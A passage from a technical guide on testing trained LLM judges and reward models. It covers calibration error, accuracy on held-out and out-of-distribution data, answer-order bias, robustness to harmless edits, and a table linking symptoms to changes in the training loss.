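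Calibration can also fail on harder questions. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a small mathematics model with a judge that gave no rationales, after calibrating the judge's probabilities on 1,024 labelled answers. During training on ordinary problems, the judge's ECE was 0.074. A second judge, with the same base model and calibration procedure but with scores read from the probabilities of the option letters, had an ECE of 0.141. On problems that the mathematics model mostly failed, the first judge's average score was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct.

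### Loss curves and accuracy

Testing starts during training, with separate validation curves for the rationale loss and the verdict loss. If the rationale loss falls while the verdict loss stays near 0.69, the judge is learning to write like its teacher but not to judge. Plotting the verdict loss both after reference rationales and after the judge's own rationales shows whether bad rationales are causing the errors.

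The next step is to measure the judge's accuracy before and after training, on held-out examples from the training source and on out-of-distribution examples, using the same scoring method as in deployment. If training raises held-out accuracy from 62% to 80% but leaves out-of-distribution accuracy at 75%, the judge has mostly learned patterns specific to its training source.

Two judges should be tested on the same examples, because the cases where they differ give a more precise comparison. Suppose that exactly one judge is right on 100 of 1,000 examples, and that the new judge is right on 60 of those 100. Its accuracy is then 2 percentage points higher than the other judge's, with a standard error of about 1 point.

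At least one test set should play no part in choosing the data or the weights. Zhuang and colleagues used a public benchmark to choose between training mixtures and say that their scores on it are not independent results. They kept DecisionPivot for the final test. Most of its questions come in pairs that differ in one detail that changes the answer, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. The 9B AutoThink model solved 22.3% of the pairs without reasoning and 59.9% with it. A developer can build similar pairs for a judge by changing one number in a correct answer to make the answer wrong.

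Accuracy by subject can also show where reasoning is worth the extra tokens. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 13 small judges with limits of 10 and 8,192 tokens. Eight of the 13 did better with the shorter limit in mathematics, while eight did better with the longer limit on general reasoning. With the longer limit, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to.

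The mathematics result doesn't conflict with the gains Zhang and colleagues found from reasoning. The judges in *SLMJURY* saw the correct answer, so they often only had to compare two numbers, whereas Zhang and colleagues' judges had to find the error themselves. *SLMJURY* also measured accuracy, not calibration.

### Order swaps

A pairwise judge should score every test pair in both orders. Suppose it gives response A a 0.8 probability of being better when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second. The printed verdicts contradict each other, so they count as a tie, but averaging the probabilities gives A a score of 0.6.

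The developer should record how often swapping the answers changes the verdict before averaging the scores from the two orders, because averaging hides position bias. A judge that always gives the first answer 0.9 ends up with an average of 0.5 for every pair. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that reasoning made Qwen3-4B more robust to answer order and to every other bias tested. That result is for one small model, and a trained judge may have learned a preference for one position from its own training data.

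### Changes that should not matter

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model loses confidence in the better answer after a change that should not affect the judgment. Five changes alter the prompt by adding quotation marks for emphasis, extra spaces around punctuation, typing errors, a random username or a random web link. The other five alter the answers by substituting synonyms, making them longer, adding Markdown formatting, translating them, or both translating and formatting them.

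For each pair, they subtract the confidence after the change from the confidence before it. The effect size is the mean of these differences divided by their standard deviation. To see whether chance could explain the mean, they flip the signs of the differences at random many times and count how often the new mean is at least as extreme as the original.

Suppose four pairs give differences of 0.05, 0.10, −0.02 and 0.07. The mean is 0.05 and the effect size is almost 1, which is large. But two of the 16 possible sign patterns give a mean at least as high, so the p-value is 0.125, and four pairs are too few to rule out chance.

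Zang and colleagues found that 21 of 26 reward models failed to stay reliable across both groups of changes. The confidence of all three generative judges fell significantly after some changes, including translation. Synonyms and translation caused the most trouble overall, but Zang and colleagues describe both as altering the core meaning of the answer. A developer should therefore read a sample of the changed answers before concluding that the judge is at fault.

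A mean can also hide a problem if confidence rises on half the pairs and falls on the other half, so changed verdicts are worth counting too.

Zang and colleagues then used ten of the reward models, five low-risk and five high-risk, to train language models with and without such changes in the training environment. The more confidence a reward model lost, the worse its language model did in the changed environment compared with the unchanged one, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Leaving out the medium-risk models probably makes the correlation look stronger than it is.

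A judge that ignored its input would pass all these tests, so the developer should also test changes that ought to alter its scores. When Zhuang and colleagues removed a supporting sentence or paragraph, the probability of the supported answer fell in 90–97% of cases. Adding an irrelevant sentence or removing an irrelevant paragraph changed that probability by less than 0.015 on average. They also asked about each option in a separate yes-or-no question. The "Yes" probabilities should sum to 1, but the sum was off by an average of 0.25 for their smallest model and 0.04 for their largest.

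The table links test results to likely causes and to changes in the training objective. The entries on answer order and harmless edits are practical suggestions, and the others draw on the experiments and derivations in earlier sections.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Change in the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent rationales, but chance-level verdicts even after reference rationales | The rationale's tokens dominate the loss | Average the two losses separately and raise the verdict weight |
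| Good verdicts after reference rationales, poor ones after the judge's own | The training rationales differ from those the judge writes | Train on the judge's own rationales, or use reinforcement learning on the verdict |
| High training accuracy, poor transfer | The judge has memorised labels or learned a shortcut | Smooth the labels over the verdict tokens, lower the verdict weight or add a rationale loss, and change the data if a shortcut remains |
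| Right verdicts with wrong reasons | Nothing in the loss measures the reasons | Multiply the verdict reward by a score for the reasons |
| Verdicts swing between all "Yes" and all "No" during training | The verdict gradients are too large or one-sided | Lower the verdict weight, use larger batches and clip the gradients |
| Probabilities near 0 or 1 that are often wrong | The score comes from one rationale, or the reward counts only right and wrong | Average over rationales and calibrate first, then try a reward based on the Brier score |
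| The verdict changes when the answers swap places | Position predicts the label in the training data | Train on both orders of every pair with equal weight |
| Confidence falls after harmless edits | The judge relies on wording or format | Add edited copies with the original labels to the verdict loss |
| Rationales become shorter and approvals more common | The loss divides each rationale by its own length | Divide all rationale losses by the same constant |
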